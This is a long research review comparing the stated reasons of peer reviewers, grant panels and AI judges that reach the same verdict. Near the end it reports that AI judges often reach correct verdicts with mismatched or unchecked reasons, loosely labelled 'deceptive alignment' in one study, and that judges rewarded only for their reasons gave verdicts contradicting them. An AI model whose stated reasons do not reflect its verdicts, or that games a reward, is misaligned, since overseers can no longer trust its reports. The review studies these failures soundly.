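Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Disagree*, built a collection of contradictory reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2020. They considered explicit contradictions too rare to find efficiently by random sampling, so they first had a language model screen about 28,000 pairs of reviews for pairs that looked contradictory. Experts then annotated 800 of the selected pairs and found at least one contradiction in 352 (44%). Because the pairs were selected this way, the 44% can't be used to estimate how often reviewers contradict each other in general. The 352 pairs are 1.3% of all those screened, but the true share may be higher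 because experts read only 800 pairs and the model may have missed some contradictions.

Deng and colleagues used disagreements to find mistakes in reviews. Their system looked for reviewers who took opposite sides on the same issue, then used the area chair's summary to decide who was right. It found at least one mistaken opinion in 22% of papers and 8% of reviews. When it looked instead for authors who disputed a reviewer's point, it found mistakes in 76% of papers and 37% of reviews.

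Authors have an interest in disputing criticism, and an area chair's summary is a rough guide to who is right. But authors also answer reviewers' points directly, whereas a reviewer can write a complete review without mentioning what the others said. Some of the difference between 22% and 76% may arise because reviewers seldom take a position on each other's points.

In August 2022, Elsevier tested a form that asked reviewers at 220 journals the same nine questions, such as whether the statistical analyses were appropriate and whether the data supported the conclusions. Malički and Mehmani studied the first two reviews of 107 manuscripts at 23 of these journals. Reviewers could skip questions, but 92% answered them all. About half also pasted in an ordinary review, which covered a median of four of the nine topics. These reviewers evidently had opinions on topics that their ordinary reviews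 left out.

Reviewers often disagreed when they were all asked the same questions. The two reviewers of a manuscript agreed at least partly about its structure and flow in 72% of cases, but about whether the data supported the conclusions in only 53% and about the statistics in 52%. Two people answering a yes-or-no question by flipping coins would agree half the time. Not all the remaining cases were disagreements, because in some of them one reviewer gave no usable answer. Still, the results suggest that reviewers rarely contradict each other in ordinary reviews partly because they rarely discuss the same thing.

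Reviewers could also agree on a question for different reasons. Malički and Mehmani counted two reviewers as agreeing if both answered yes and offered suggestions, even if one wanted more readable wording and the other wanted a definition of one of the study's outcomes. So the figures show how often reviewers reached the same judgment about a topic, which is a looser test than whether they made the same point.

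While the form was in use, the two reviewers made the same overall recommendation for 41% of manuscripts, up from 31% at the same journals in earlier years. Elsevier did not assign the form at random, so something else may have caused the increase.

Prompting reviewers to discuss the same topics seems to produce slightly more shared criticisms, but the great majority of their points still differ. In 2023 only, ICLR's review form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. Gusev found that deleting the text in that field lowered overlap by 1.1 percentage points, whereas deleting a general field for questions from the 2024 reviews lowered it by 0.2.

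### Linking scores to reasons

In *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis of Scientific Reviews*, Chakraborty, Goyal and Mukherjee (2020) come closest to answering whether reviewers who give equal scores share more reasons than other pairs. They trained a program to find sentences about eight aspects of a paper, including clarity, originality and soundness, and to label each sentence positive, negative or neutral. They then applied it to reviews from ICLR 2017 to 2019 and measured how far a paper's reviewers differed on each aspect.

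For all eight aspects, papers whose reviewers differed more on the aspect also received more widely spread scores on average. Reviewers who give similar scores therefore tend to have similar opinions of a paper's clarity or soundness. The result is informative for only seven of the aspects, because the eighth is the recommendation itself, as in "I strongly recommend to accept this paper," which would be expected to match the score.

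The link between these aspects and scores is loose, however. Chakraborty and colleagues tried to predict from the eight aspects whether a review's score fell in the upper or lower half of the scale. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the upper half. Soundness and the impact of the ideas mattered most, and originality mattered little. The program's errors probably weakened the link, but the eight aspects are also a coarse summary and may leave out much of what determines a score.

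Reviewers can also share an opinion on an aspect without raising the same points. Two reviewers can both be negative about soundness when one objects to a proof and the other to the choice of data. They would count as similar in this analysis but as having no points in common in Gusev's.

None of the other work on criticisms described here reports how often reviewers who gave equal scores raised the same points. Fiske and Fogg, Gusev, and Deng and colleagues describe reviewers of the same paper regardless of their scores. Malički and Mehmani report how often reviewers agreed on each question and how often they made the same recommendation, but not whether the same pairs did both. Overall overlap is low, so many reviewers with equal scores probably gave different reasons, but an average over all pairs cannot show how many.

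## What do grant reviewers and panels show?

NIH's grant reviewers score each application and list its strengths and weaknesses, so researchers can study how reviewers turn comments into scores. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison did this in a 2018 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. NIH keeps its reviews confidential, so the researchers recreated the process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications. NIH had funded all 25, some only after revision.

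### From comments to a number

*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a university news report (Hamilton, 2018), describes a study in which researchers identified the strengths and weaknesses in each written critique and compared them with the score. Individual reviewers were consistent in how their comments related to their scores, but they disagreed with one another on both the scores and the strengths and weaknesses. They also had no common way of turning a given number of weaknesses into a score.

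Suppose one reviewer lists two weaknesses and gives a 4, while another lists seven and also gives a 4. The second reviewer may think less of the application but use the scale more generously, or may habitually write down every small problem. A funder who sees only the scores can't tell which explanation is right. Equal counts of weaknesses wouldn't show that the reviewers had the same reasons either, because two people who each list four weaknesses may have none in common.

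In *Peer review*, an experiment on risk in grant proposals, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) examined more directly how reviewers get from comments to a score. They wrote mock comments from a lead reviewer, varied the risks and weaknesses in them, and asked other reviewers to score the proposals from these comments. The risks predicted the scores more strongly than the strengths did, which lends some support to counting only criticisms when comparing reviews. The reviewers' general leniency also predicted their scores, so reviewers who read the same reasons could still give different scores.

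The *Technical Report on Feedback on Peer Review Quality Surveys*, from Canada's health research funder, CIHR, shows that 55% of applicants disagreed that the written reviews they received matched the ratings, while 20% agreed. Disappointment at being rejected probably explains some of this, since 55% of successful applicants thought the reviews and ratings matched, compared with 10% of unsuccessful ones.

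NIH's *Writing Effective Critiques for Research Applications* (2024) tells reviewers to make the text of each scored section consistent with its score. Reviewers can do that by changing either the score or the text, so when a critique fits its score, the reviewer may have chosen the comments to suit a number already in mind.

### When nearly every application is good

The 2018 study estimated the reliability of the scores, measured by the intraclass correlation, at exactly 0, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. Some writers have cited it as evidence that peer review is arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) object in *When zero may not be zero* that the applications were too similar to support that conclusion. Funded applications like these come from roughly the top 18% of submissions, and the intraclass correlation falls when the work under review is all of similar quality. The same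 thing happens at journals whose editors screen out weak papers.

For example, if differences in quality and differences between reviewers each contribute a variance of 1 in a full pool of applications, reliability is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If a researcher keeps only the best applications and the variance in quality falls to 0.1, reliability drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.09, even though the reviewers are no less consistent.

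Erosheva and colleagues examined two sets of scores that covered the full range of applications, one from 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences and the other from a sample of 2,076 applications to NIH. Reliability was above 0.6 in both, but when they kept only the best applications, an estimate of zero became quite plausible. They also showed that with only a few reviewers per application, the estimate can be zero even when the true reliability is higher.

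So the 2018 result does not show that reviewers can't tell good applications from bad ones. But funders still have to choose among the good ones, and reviewers agree least about which of those to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding cutoff of 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Yet their scores were further apart on the poorer applications. This is possible because scores of 3 and 4 are both worse than the cutoff, while scores of 1.5 and 2.5 are equally far apart but fall on opposite sides of it.

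Results from the European Union's Marie Curie Actions, which fund researchers' training and mobility, seem to contradict the American ones. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reports that agreement between reviewers was generally very high. Usually three experts assessed a proposal independently and then held a consensus meeting. Agreement was already high in the independent assessments, so the meetings can't fully explain it. Pina and colleagues suggest that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason.

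Pina and colleagues measured agreement by average deviation, which is how far reviewers' scores for the same application lie, on average, from their mean. If three reviewers give a 5, a 6 and a 7, the mean is 6 and the average deviation is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. This measure differs from reliability, which high quality would be a strange way to explain, since a uniformly strong pool lowers reliability. Average deviation can be low simply because reviewers use only a few neighboring grades, as at *SciPost Physics*. It also depends on the scoring scale, since half a point means more on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point one.

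Close scores and low reliability appear together at the Foundation Dam, a Norwegian health funder. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) compared it with three other funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* and found that its reviewers' scores were the closest together, with an average deviation of 0.54 on a seven-point scale, but the reliability of a single review was the lowest of the four, at 0.18. Its scores also varied the least overall, so there was little difference between applications for reviewers to agree on. The high agreement in the Marie Curie Actions and the zero in the American study may therefore reflect similar reviewing of strong applications, measured in two ways.

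### What changes when a panel talks

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) studied panel discussion in *Your comments are meaner than your score*. They set up four panels, with 42 experienced NIH reviewers in total, and drew each panel's applications from the same pool of 25. Before a panel met, three of its reviewers read and scored each application. The panel then discussed only the half with the best average preliminary scores, as NIH panels do.

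The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is negative when scores differ more than chance would predict.

| Scores | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Preliminary, discussed applications only | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| Assigned reviewers' final scores | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel's final scores | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Discussion clearly brought panel members' scores closer together. This is partly because the assigned reviewers set a range for everyone else's scores, but the assigned reviewers' own scores also converged. On each panel, the gap between their highest and lowest scores shrank by about a point.

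Pier and colleagues conclude that discussion also made the panels agree less with each other. The fall in alpha, a measure of agreement, from 0.231 before discussion to −0.052 after overstates the evidence for this, because the first figure covers all the applications and the second covers only those that panels discussed. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was close to zero both before and after discussion.

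A better comparison uses the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. The gap between the highest and lowest panel average grew from 0.71 points in the preliminary scores to 1.31 in the final scores, but the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Part of it may have occurred because panels discussed only applications with good preliminary averages, which limited how much those averages could differ but did not limit the final scores.

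For one application, three panels began with average scores of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3, and their assigned reviewers ended with averages of 4.7, 3.0 and 2.0. At the least, discussion did not bring the panels together. Pier and colleagues cite a similar result from the Academy of Finland, where researchers randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make those reviewers' evaluations more reliable either.

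### Did the reasons converge, or only the numbers?

Pier and colleagues filmed the four meetings and looked for what they call score calibration talk, in which reviewers explain their own scores or panelists challenge someone else's. They found 71 instances, 56 of them explanations and 15 challenges, which took up about 31 minutes in total.

In one case, all three assigned reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that the panel had heard some serious concerns and that a 4 was a very good score, and all three changed to a 5. The panel had already discussed those concerns, so the reviewers seem to have changed their minds about what a 4 means rather than about the application. They agreed with one another before and after the change, but the assigned reviewers on another panel gave the same application an average of 3.

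In another case, one reviewer did take up another's reasons. Three reviewers gave preliminary scores of 1, 5 and 3. The second reviewer changed the 5 to a 3, mentioned the strengths that the first had described, and admitted to having been too harsh. The first reviewer moved from 1 to 2 without explaining why. The final scores of 2, 3 and 3 were much closer.

Reviewers can also use a score to encourage applicants. One reviewer gave an application a 4 after a lukewarm summary, and a panelist said it sounded more like a 5 (lower scores are better). The reviewer listed some strengths, said the score would improve to a 2 if the applicants fixed a key weakness, and agreed that the 4 was meant as encouragement. Another reviewer might give the same application a 4 based only on its quality.

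Panels with more challenges also had more score changes (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation between reviewers' explanations of their own scores and score changes was only 0.11. These figures come from just four panels, so they are suggestive at best, and Pier and colleagues warn against drawing strong inferences from them.

The examples show that discussion can change reviewers' reasons, their scores or both, but not how often each happens. Pier and colleagues analyzed what reviewers said about scores and did not compare their full reasons before and after the meeting. A researcher could measure how often each changes by asking panel members to write down their main reasons privately at both points. If the scores converged but the reasons did not, the panel would have agreed mainly on how to use the scale.

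Discussion often has a limited effect on which applications get money. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that only 10% to 13% of proposals cross the funding line because of discussion. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a larger change at one national funder, where only 13 of the top 25 proposals after the second phase had been in the top 25 after the first. Patients and other stakeholders joined the scientists in the second phase, so the new reviewers, as well as discussion, could have changed the ranking.

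### Which reviewers agree more

Hesselberg and colleagues looked for factors that might explain disagreement among reviewers in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, covering 2013 to 2024. They registered their questions and methods before analyzing the data. After excluding incomplete records and applications without comparable reviews, they had 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications. The average deviation was 0.57 on a scale from 1 to 7.

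| Comparison | Difference in average deviation |
|---|---|
| Outside subject expert, compared with another in-depth reviewer | 15% higher |
| Humanities, compared with mathematics and natural sciences | 13% higher |
| Reviews ten years later | 12% lower |
| In-depth reviewer, compared with an ordinary panel member | 6% lower |
| Reviewers all of one gender, compared with an even split | 2% lower |
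| Reviewers with a wider spread of ages (by one standard deviation) | 1% higher |

Even the largest of these differences is less than a tenth of a point. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected subject experts to agree more than other reviewers. They suggest that experts may be more aware of issues that informed people disagree about, which would fit the idea that reviewers disagree partly because they notice different things. But the funders did not assign reviewers at random, and experts may have received the most complex applications.

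Differences in reviewers' general harshness explain little of their disagreement. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every reviewer's scores to remove these differences, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of it was specific to an application or to one reviewer's opinion of that application. Similarly, in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, reviewers' opinions of particular papers still differed after the organizers corrected for general harshness. Hesselberg's result also suggests that a fixed habit of marking up or down doesn't fully explain why reviewers turn comments into scores differently. For example, a reviewer who is strict about statistics but relaxed about novelty might seem harsh on one application and generous on the next.

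Training reviewers to use a scoring scale can address only some of their disagreement. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, had 75 public health professors score short descriptions of proposals on NIH's scale. Those who had watched a training video agreed more with one another and more often gave the score that the scale called for. Since everyone read the same descriptions, the video could improve only how they turned a description into a score. In real review, people also form different descriptions of the same application.

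Results with real applications are less encouraging. Hesselberg's team had earlier run a randomized trial, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, to test whether feedback would increase agreement among reviewers. In the 2026 paper, they mention a Norwegian funder where a single review's reliability was still only 0.29 after an intervention meant to raise agreement. They also cite a Cochrane review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training, for grants and journals combined, and no clear evidence that any method works.

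### Comparing the written critiques

Most of this research concerns scores. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues complained in *Peer Review of Grant Applications* (2012) that studies of poor agreement usually looked at scores and did not investigate why reviewers disagreed. They collected French and international calls for proposals and assessment guidelines, and studied how reviewers used the criteria in practice.

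*Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* examined 39,280 review reports and found that reviewers address funders' criteria, but that the attention they give them varies considerably from report to report. So two reviewers who fill in the same form and give the same score may have written mostly about different criteria.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) compared reviewers' scores and wording in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* They had 412 scientists each review three of 48 proposals for R01 grants, NIH's main research grants. Half of the proposals had won funding at the first attempt, and the rest had won it only after revision. Reviewers saw the original, unsuccessful versions of the revised proposals. The average overall impact score from three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.2, and it would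 take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

Forscher and colleagues then counted words in nine categories, such as negative terms ("questionable"), positive terms ("convincing") and superlatives ("outstanding"). Reviewers of the same proposal hardly agreed in how often they used each kind of word. With three reviewers, reliability was essentially zero, and reaching 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers. But individual reviewers used similar language from one proposal to the next.

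This is evidence about reviewers' style more than their reasons. One reviewer may call the sample size questionable while another calls the hypothesis questionable, and both count as using a negative word. Two reviewers who write "too few patients" and "underpowered" make much the same criticism in different words. Forscher and colleagues acknowledge that a method that considered context might find more agreement.

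None of these studies compares the critiques of reviewers who gave an application the same score, but Forscher and colleagues' data would suit this comparison well. At least 21 people reviewed each proposal on a nine-point scale, so each proposal has at least 15 pairs of reviewers with equal scores, however the scores were distributed. Someone with access to the critiques could split them into individual points, as Gusev did for conference reviews, and check whether those pairs share more criticisms than pairs whose scores differ.

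## When an AI judge and a person reach the same verdict, do their reasons match?

Studies of human reviewers rarely isolate pairs who gave equal scores, but researchers have compared the reasons of AI judges and people who reached the same verdict. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' and clinicians' judgments of whether chatbots' answers to medical questions were complete, meaning they left out nothing a patient needed to stay safe. When a model and a clinician both considered an answer incomplete, the model raised the clinician's main concerns in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapped with them in 45.2% and missed them entirely in 30.2%.

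In one case, a chatbot gave advice about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician scored the answer 50% for completeness and the LLM judge scored it 60%, so both rated it incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge marked the answer down for not explaining when to stop exercising and get help, for instance after painful contractions, and for not mentioning conditions such as preeclampsia that can make lifting unsafe. A patient might benefit from all of this advice, but DeLucia and colleagues point out that a program rewriting answers using only the judge's explanations would fix the wrong gaps.

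When the AI judge and the clinician both considered an answer complete, their reasons matched in 49.4% of cases and did not match at all in 49.3%. These figures are harder to interpret because an evaluator who finds nothing missing has little to explain. For example, the reasons counted as matching if neither evaluator found an omission, and as different if the judge mentioned a small gap that the clinician had not. Many of the mismatches therefore concern details too minor to change the verdict.

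### Where the verdicts and reasons came from

The clinicians' verdicts came from two datasets. For MedExpert, clinicians read 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, listed what each answer left out and rated the possible harm. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if any omission was worse than mild, and 34% were incomplete by this standard.

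Clinicians wrote HealthBench's lists of what a good answer to each question should include, but the dataset came without scores for the answers. DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check 1,281 answers against the lists and counted an answer as incomplete if it met fewer than three-quarters of the criteria. By this rule 77% were incomplete, even though the dataset presents them all as ideal answers. A clinician who read them might have been more lenient. The judges' published detection rates imply that around four-fifths of the shared "incomplete" verdicts came from HealthBench, so most of the verdicts attributed to clinicians in these cases were based on GPT-4.1's checks against clinicians' lists.

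A language model, GPT-5 Mini, decided whether the two explanations matched, guided by a few examples that two of the researchers had labeled. DeLucia and colleagues give no error rate for this step, and matching errors can badly distort the results, as they did in Kim and colleagues' comparison of human reviews. GPT-5 Mini was also one of the study's three judges, so it sometimes compared its own explanation with the clinician's.

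The matching rule ignored any extra concerns the judge raised, so a judge that listed twenty possible gaps could fully match a clinician who named only one of them. What counts as a partial match is less clear. DeLucia and colleagues describe it as the same general area with different specifics, but they told GPT-5 Mini to use the label when the judge had found some of the clinician's concerns and not others. The weightlifting judge might have earned a partial match under the first, looser description, since both explanations concerned safety during exercise. The share of pairs with at least one specific omission in common could therefore be anywhere from about 25% to 70%.

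### How much of the agreement was luck?

The judges were poor at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across three models and several rubrics. Clinicians using these judges to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers.

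The counts of verdicts are similarly discouraging.

| | Clinician: incomplete | Clinician: complete |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: incomplete | 8,725 | 3,440 |
| Judge: complete | 8,759 | 6,211 |

The judges and clinicians agreed 55% of the time. If the judges had called the same number of answers incomplete but picked them at random, the two groups would have agreed 49% of the time, so kappa is only 0.13. They shared 8,725 "incomplete" verdicts, compared with about 7,800 expected by chance.

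Even this small advantage over chance may be inflated. In one setup, the judges received the same HealthBench lists that GPT-4.1 had used to produce the clinicians' verdicts, so they were bound to agree with those verdicts. DeLucia and colleagues write that they excluded this setup when they compared reasons, but their counts appear to include it. Three models using five rubrics on 1,821 answers would produce 27,315 verdicts, and the table adds up to 27,135. Without this setup, the total would be at most 23,472. Excluding it, based on the published accuracy figures, lowers the judges' agreement with clinicians to about 50%, compared with 48% by chance.

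So the 24.6% figure mostly describes judges that could not do the task. A judge that calls an answer incomplete more or less at random can't be expected to name the omission that worried the clinician. The study is good evidence that we can infer little about a weak judge's reasons from a shared verdict, but it can't show whether a judge that reliably agreed with clinicians would share their reasons. The newest of the three models, GPT-5 Mini, is a small model from August 2025.

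When an AI judge passed an answer that the clinician had failed, the most common problem was that the judge never mentioned the clinician's concern. This happened in 49% to 77% of such cases, depending on the rubric. Adding a few worked examples to the simplest rubric helped judges notice more of the clinicians' concerns but didn't teach them to give those concerns the same weight. The share of cases in which the judge never mentioned the concern fell from 77.0% to 49.9%, but the share in which it noticed the concern and dismissed it as minor rose by 27.3 percentage points.

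### How often do people share reasons?

The 24.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two clinicians who both fail an answer name the same omission, and DeLucia and colleagues did not compare clinicians with each other. Two other medical studies come close to making that comparison. In one, *IatroBench* (2026), two physicians rated the harm from what AI responses left out and gave exactly the same rating 69% of the time, as did a physician and an AI judge. But these ratings measure severity, so two physicians could give the same rating with different omissions in mind.

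*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined cases that physicians had graded for HealthBench, 94.1% of which had exactly two graders. The physicians marked whether an answer met a criterion that someone else had supplied, so their marks can show whether two physicians agree about that criterion, but not whether both would have raised it themselves.

Better comparisons exist for simpler tasks. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduces LiveNLI, one of the two datasets that Hong and colleagues later used to study judgments about pairs of sentences. It contains at least ten explanations for each of 122 items, collected from 48 people. Earlier annotators had disagreed about most of these items.

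In one item, a speaker says they're sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the second sentence reads "I'm so sick of summer." Two people judged the second sentence probably false, one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer, when everything is alive. Jiang and colleagues counted explanations as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. They found only 16 cases like this one, equivalent to about 13% of the items.

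With at least ten people per item, there were many chances to find such a case, so 13% is low. The rate is low because the standard for calling two reasons different was strict. Hong and colleagues found far more variation in the same dataset using eight categories.

Hong and colleagues also provide some evidence that people who agree on an answer are more likely to give similar reasons. In their other dataset, 76% of pairs of explanations fell into the same category when all four annotators gave the same answer, compared with 60% when one annotator dissented and 50% when the four gave three different answers. In LiveNLI the difference was small, with corresponding figures of 62%, 56% and 54%.

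Personal habits may explain some of the remaining differences in people's reasons. One LiveNLI annotator drew inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% or less. People with such different habits will often explain the same answer differently, whatever the item.

Machidon and colleagues' study of moral questions has the most useful baseline, because people and models chose reasons from the same lists. The strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, each gave the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of the questions. The table shows how closely the chosen reasons matched. The first two rows give the Jaccard index, because annotators could choose several principles, and the last two give the share of pairs who chose the same reason.

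| Reason chosen | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Moral principles that make an action wrong | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Moral principles that bear on an excuse | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Main reason for accepting or rejecting an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Why an expectation is or is not reasonable | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The overlap between a person and a model is 0.35, but two people reach only 0.42. In all four rows of the table, the agreement between people and models was 83% to 89% of the agreement between two people. Machidon and colleagues emphasize that models favor different moral principles from people, and the table supports a modest version of that claim. The figures for models also include weaker open models, so it is unclear whether the strongest ones came closer to people.

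Choosing from a short list is much easier than finding what a medical answer leaves out, so these results can't tell us how often two clinicians who both fail an answer would name the same main concern. But they do show why that figure matters. If it were 30%, a judge that agreed 24.6% of the time would be nearly as good as a second clinician, whereas if it were 80%, the judge would be far worse.

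### Scoring a judge against a human list

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to score the reasons an AI judge gives for choosing the better of two responses. The researchers, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people had compared pairs of responses and explained their choices. They took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: code, science and engineering, general conversation, and tasks in several languages.

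GPT-5 turned the human comments on each comparison into a checklist of separate reasons. It kept specific complaints that the evidence supported, merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks such as "overall poor." Wang and colleagues kept only comparisons with three to seven reasons, which averaged 4.4 each. They inspected 93 of the checklists by hand and found that the lists reflected the original comments.

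Each AI judge then listed its five most important reasons and gave a verdict. Another model compared the two lists, scoring each possible match from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (the same point with the same key details). Each reason could match at most one reason on the other list, so that a judge could not get credit for several human reasons with one sweeping complaint. The final measure, which Wang and colleagues call rationale consistency, is:

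rationale consistency = average over all comparisons of (highest possible total match score / number of human reasons)

This is a form of coverage, the measure Kim and colleagues used for human reviewers, with partial credit for inexact matches. If a judge fully matches two of four human reasons, half matches another and misses the last, it scores 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, show why the measure can be useful. A user had asked for ads for a product called Tips, with the theme of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit 100." People preferred Response B, and so did both models. The human checklist had four reasons:

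| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Response A never names the product. | Found | Missed |
| Response A exceeds 100 characters. | Found | Missed |
| Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. | Found | Missed |
| Response A uses hashtags, which do not suit ads. | Missed | Missed |

The smaller model, o3-mini, listed Response B's "Under 100 Characters" label as a strength, apparently without checking the length of the ads. It also listed B's emoji and clear layout as strengths. On this comparison, o3 scored 75% and o3-mini scored 0%, although a test of verdicts alone would have marked both correct.

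The same gap appeared across the benchmark. Wang and colleagues tested 19 models and found that o3-mini chose the preferred response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but had much lower rationale consistency.

Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment," meaning only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Nothing in the study suggests that o3-mini intended to deceive anyone, and a judge's stated reasons do not establish what produced its verdict.

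### Is the human list the right standard?

The best models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' judgment is far from human judgment, but the measure has no human baseline, and a person might not score much higher.

One problem is that the checklists do not represent any one person's reasons. In the examples that Wang and colleagues publish, GPT-5 merged three evaluators' comments into each checklist. One comparison concerned a user's claim that a politician had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. The merged checklist faulted the worse response for making a claim without evidence, failing to deny the hypnosis story directly, and digressing into the difference between metaphors and literal statements. One evaluator's published comment made only the first of these three complaints, so that person would have scored 33% on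 this comparison, less than the best models' average.

GPT-5 also dropped points on which the evaluators contradicted each other, so the checklist looks like a consensus even when people disagreed. In the Thatcher example, one evaluator praised the worse response for naming the right politician, but another complained that it never pointed out that the user had the name wrong. GPT-5 dropped the praise because of that complaint.

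Some reasons on a checklist are also debatable. Plenty of real ads use hashtags, so a judge could reasonably ignore the complaint about them. The user's "count limit 100" might have meant words rather than characters, in which case Response A did not break it. A judge can also find a real fault that none of the evaluators noticed. It gets no credit for this, and because it can list only five reasons, the extra fault may displace one on the checklist.

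These problems make it hard to say what a score of 0.4 means, but they affect comparisons between models less, since every model is scored against the same checklists. Replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores, and the models ranked similarly on 207 creative writing comparisons from a different group of annotators. The large gap between o3 and o3-mini is therefore more informative than the score of either one. To get a human baseline, researchers could build each checklist from two evaluators' comments and score the third evaluator against it.

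*R-Align* (2026) uses a narrower standard. A model picks out the decisive factors in a human expert's explanation, such as a factual error or a failure to follow instructions, then checks whether the AI judge named them. If the hashtags had not affected the human's choice, a judge would not be penalized for leaving them out. The method depends on the model correctly guessing which factors were decisive, and people's comments do not always make that clear.

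Researchers can also ask an expert whether the reasons are good enough, without comparing them with a list. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, did this for a text classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The classifier gives no explanation, so the researchers used two techniques to extract the passages that seemed to drive its predictions. A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases. For one technique, the passages from nine cases neither supported a finding of violation nor gave enough information to reach one. For the other, this was true of seven.

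Many of these passages were fragments, such as "agreement . 7 . on," so the result may reflect the extraction techniques more than the law. An LLM judge that writes full sentences would be easier to assess. The method's advantage over a checklist is that an expert can accept a good reason no one else thought of. But it is expensive, and Namazov and colleagues found that language models could not reliably replace the expert. The best of three models agreed with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient at a kappa of 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71.

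An AI judge can argue consistently for the wrong verdict, so someone has to check whether its reasons are true and important, as well as whether they support the verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, used a program to work out which verdict each explanation implied. When the judges' verdicts differed from people's, 65.8% of the explanations still supported the judge's own verdict.

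### Training judges on reasons

Developers often train AI judges by rewarding them for choosing whichever of two responses people preferred. A judge with useless reasons will still be right about half the time, and training will then reinforce those reasons along with the verdict.

Wang and colleagues tested whether rewarding the judge's reasons as well as its verdict would help. They multiplied a score for the verdict (1 if correct, 0 if not) by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the human checklist. The score for reasons was higher if the matching reasons came early in the judge's list. For example, with a four-item checklist, a judge whose first two reasons matched would score (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.50 for its reasons, while a judge for which only the fourth and fifth matched would score (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

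They trained other judges in the same way but rewarded only the verdict. The table shows how rationale consistency changed.

| Test | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 comparisons | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Training AI judges on verdicts alone made their reasons less like people's, although they learned to pick the preferred response almost as well during training as judges trained on reasons. Training on reasons brought the judges' reasons much closer to people's on HelpSteer3, the source of the training checklists, but hardly at all on creative writing, where it mainly prevented the decline.

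Among judges trained only on verdicts, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Training on reasons cut that share to almost zero. The checklists probably explain part of this drop, because Wang and colleagues had told GPT-5 to keep only faults in them, so praise could add little to a judge's reward.

Better evidence comes from tests that do not depend on the checklists. On two benchmarks of judging accuracy, the larger of two trained judges averaged 84.6% when Wang and colleagues rewarded its reasons and 80.3% when they did not. The smaller judge averaged 82.9% with the reward and 76.8% without it. The researchers then used each version of the larger judge to train another model. The model trained with the judge whose reasons had been rewarded scored 69.1% on a creative writing test, compared with 62.0% for the other. So reasons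 closer to people's seem to have made the judges more accurate.

Rewarding the judges only for their reasons led them to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons, because the reward did not depend on the verdict.

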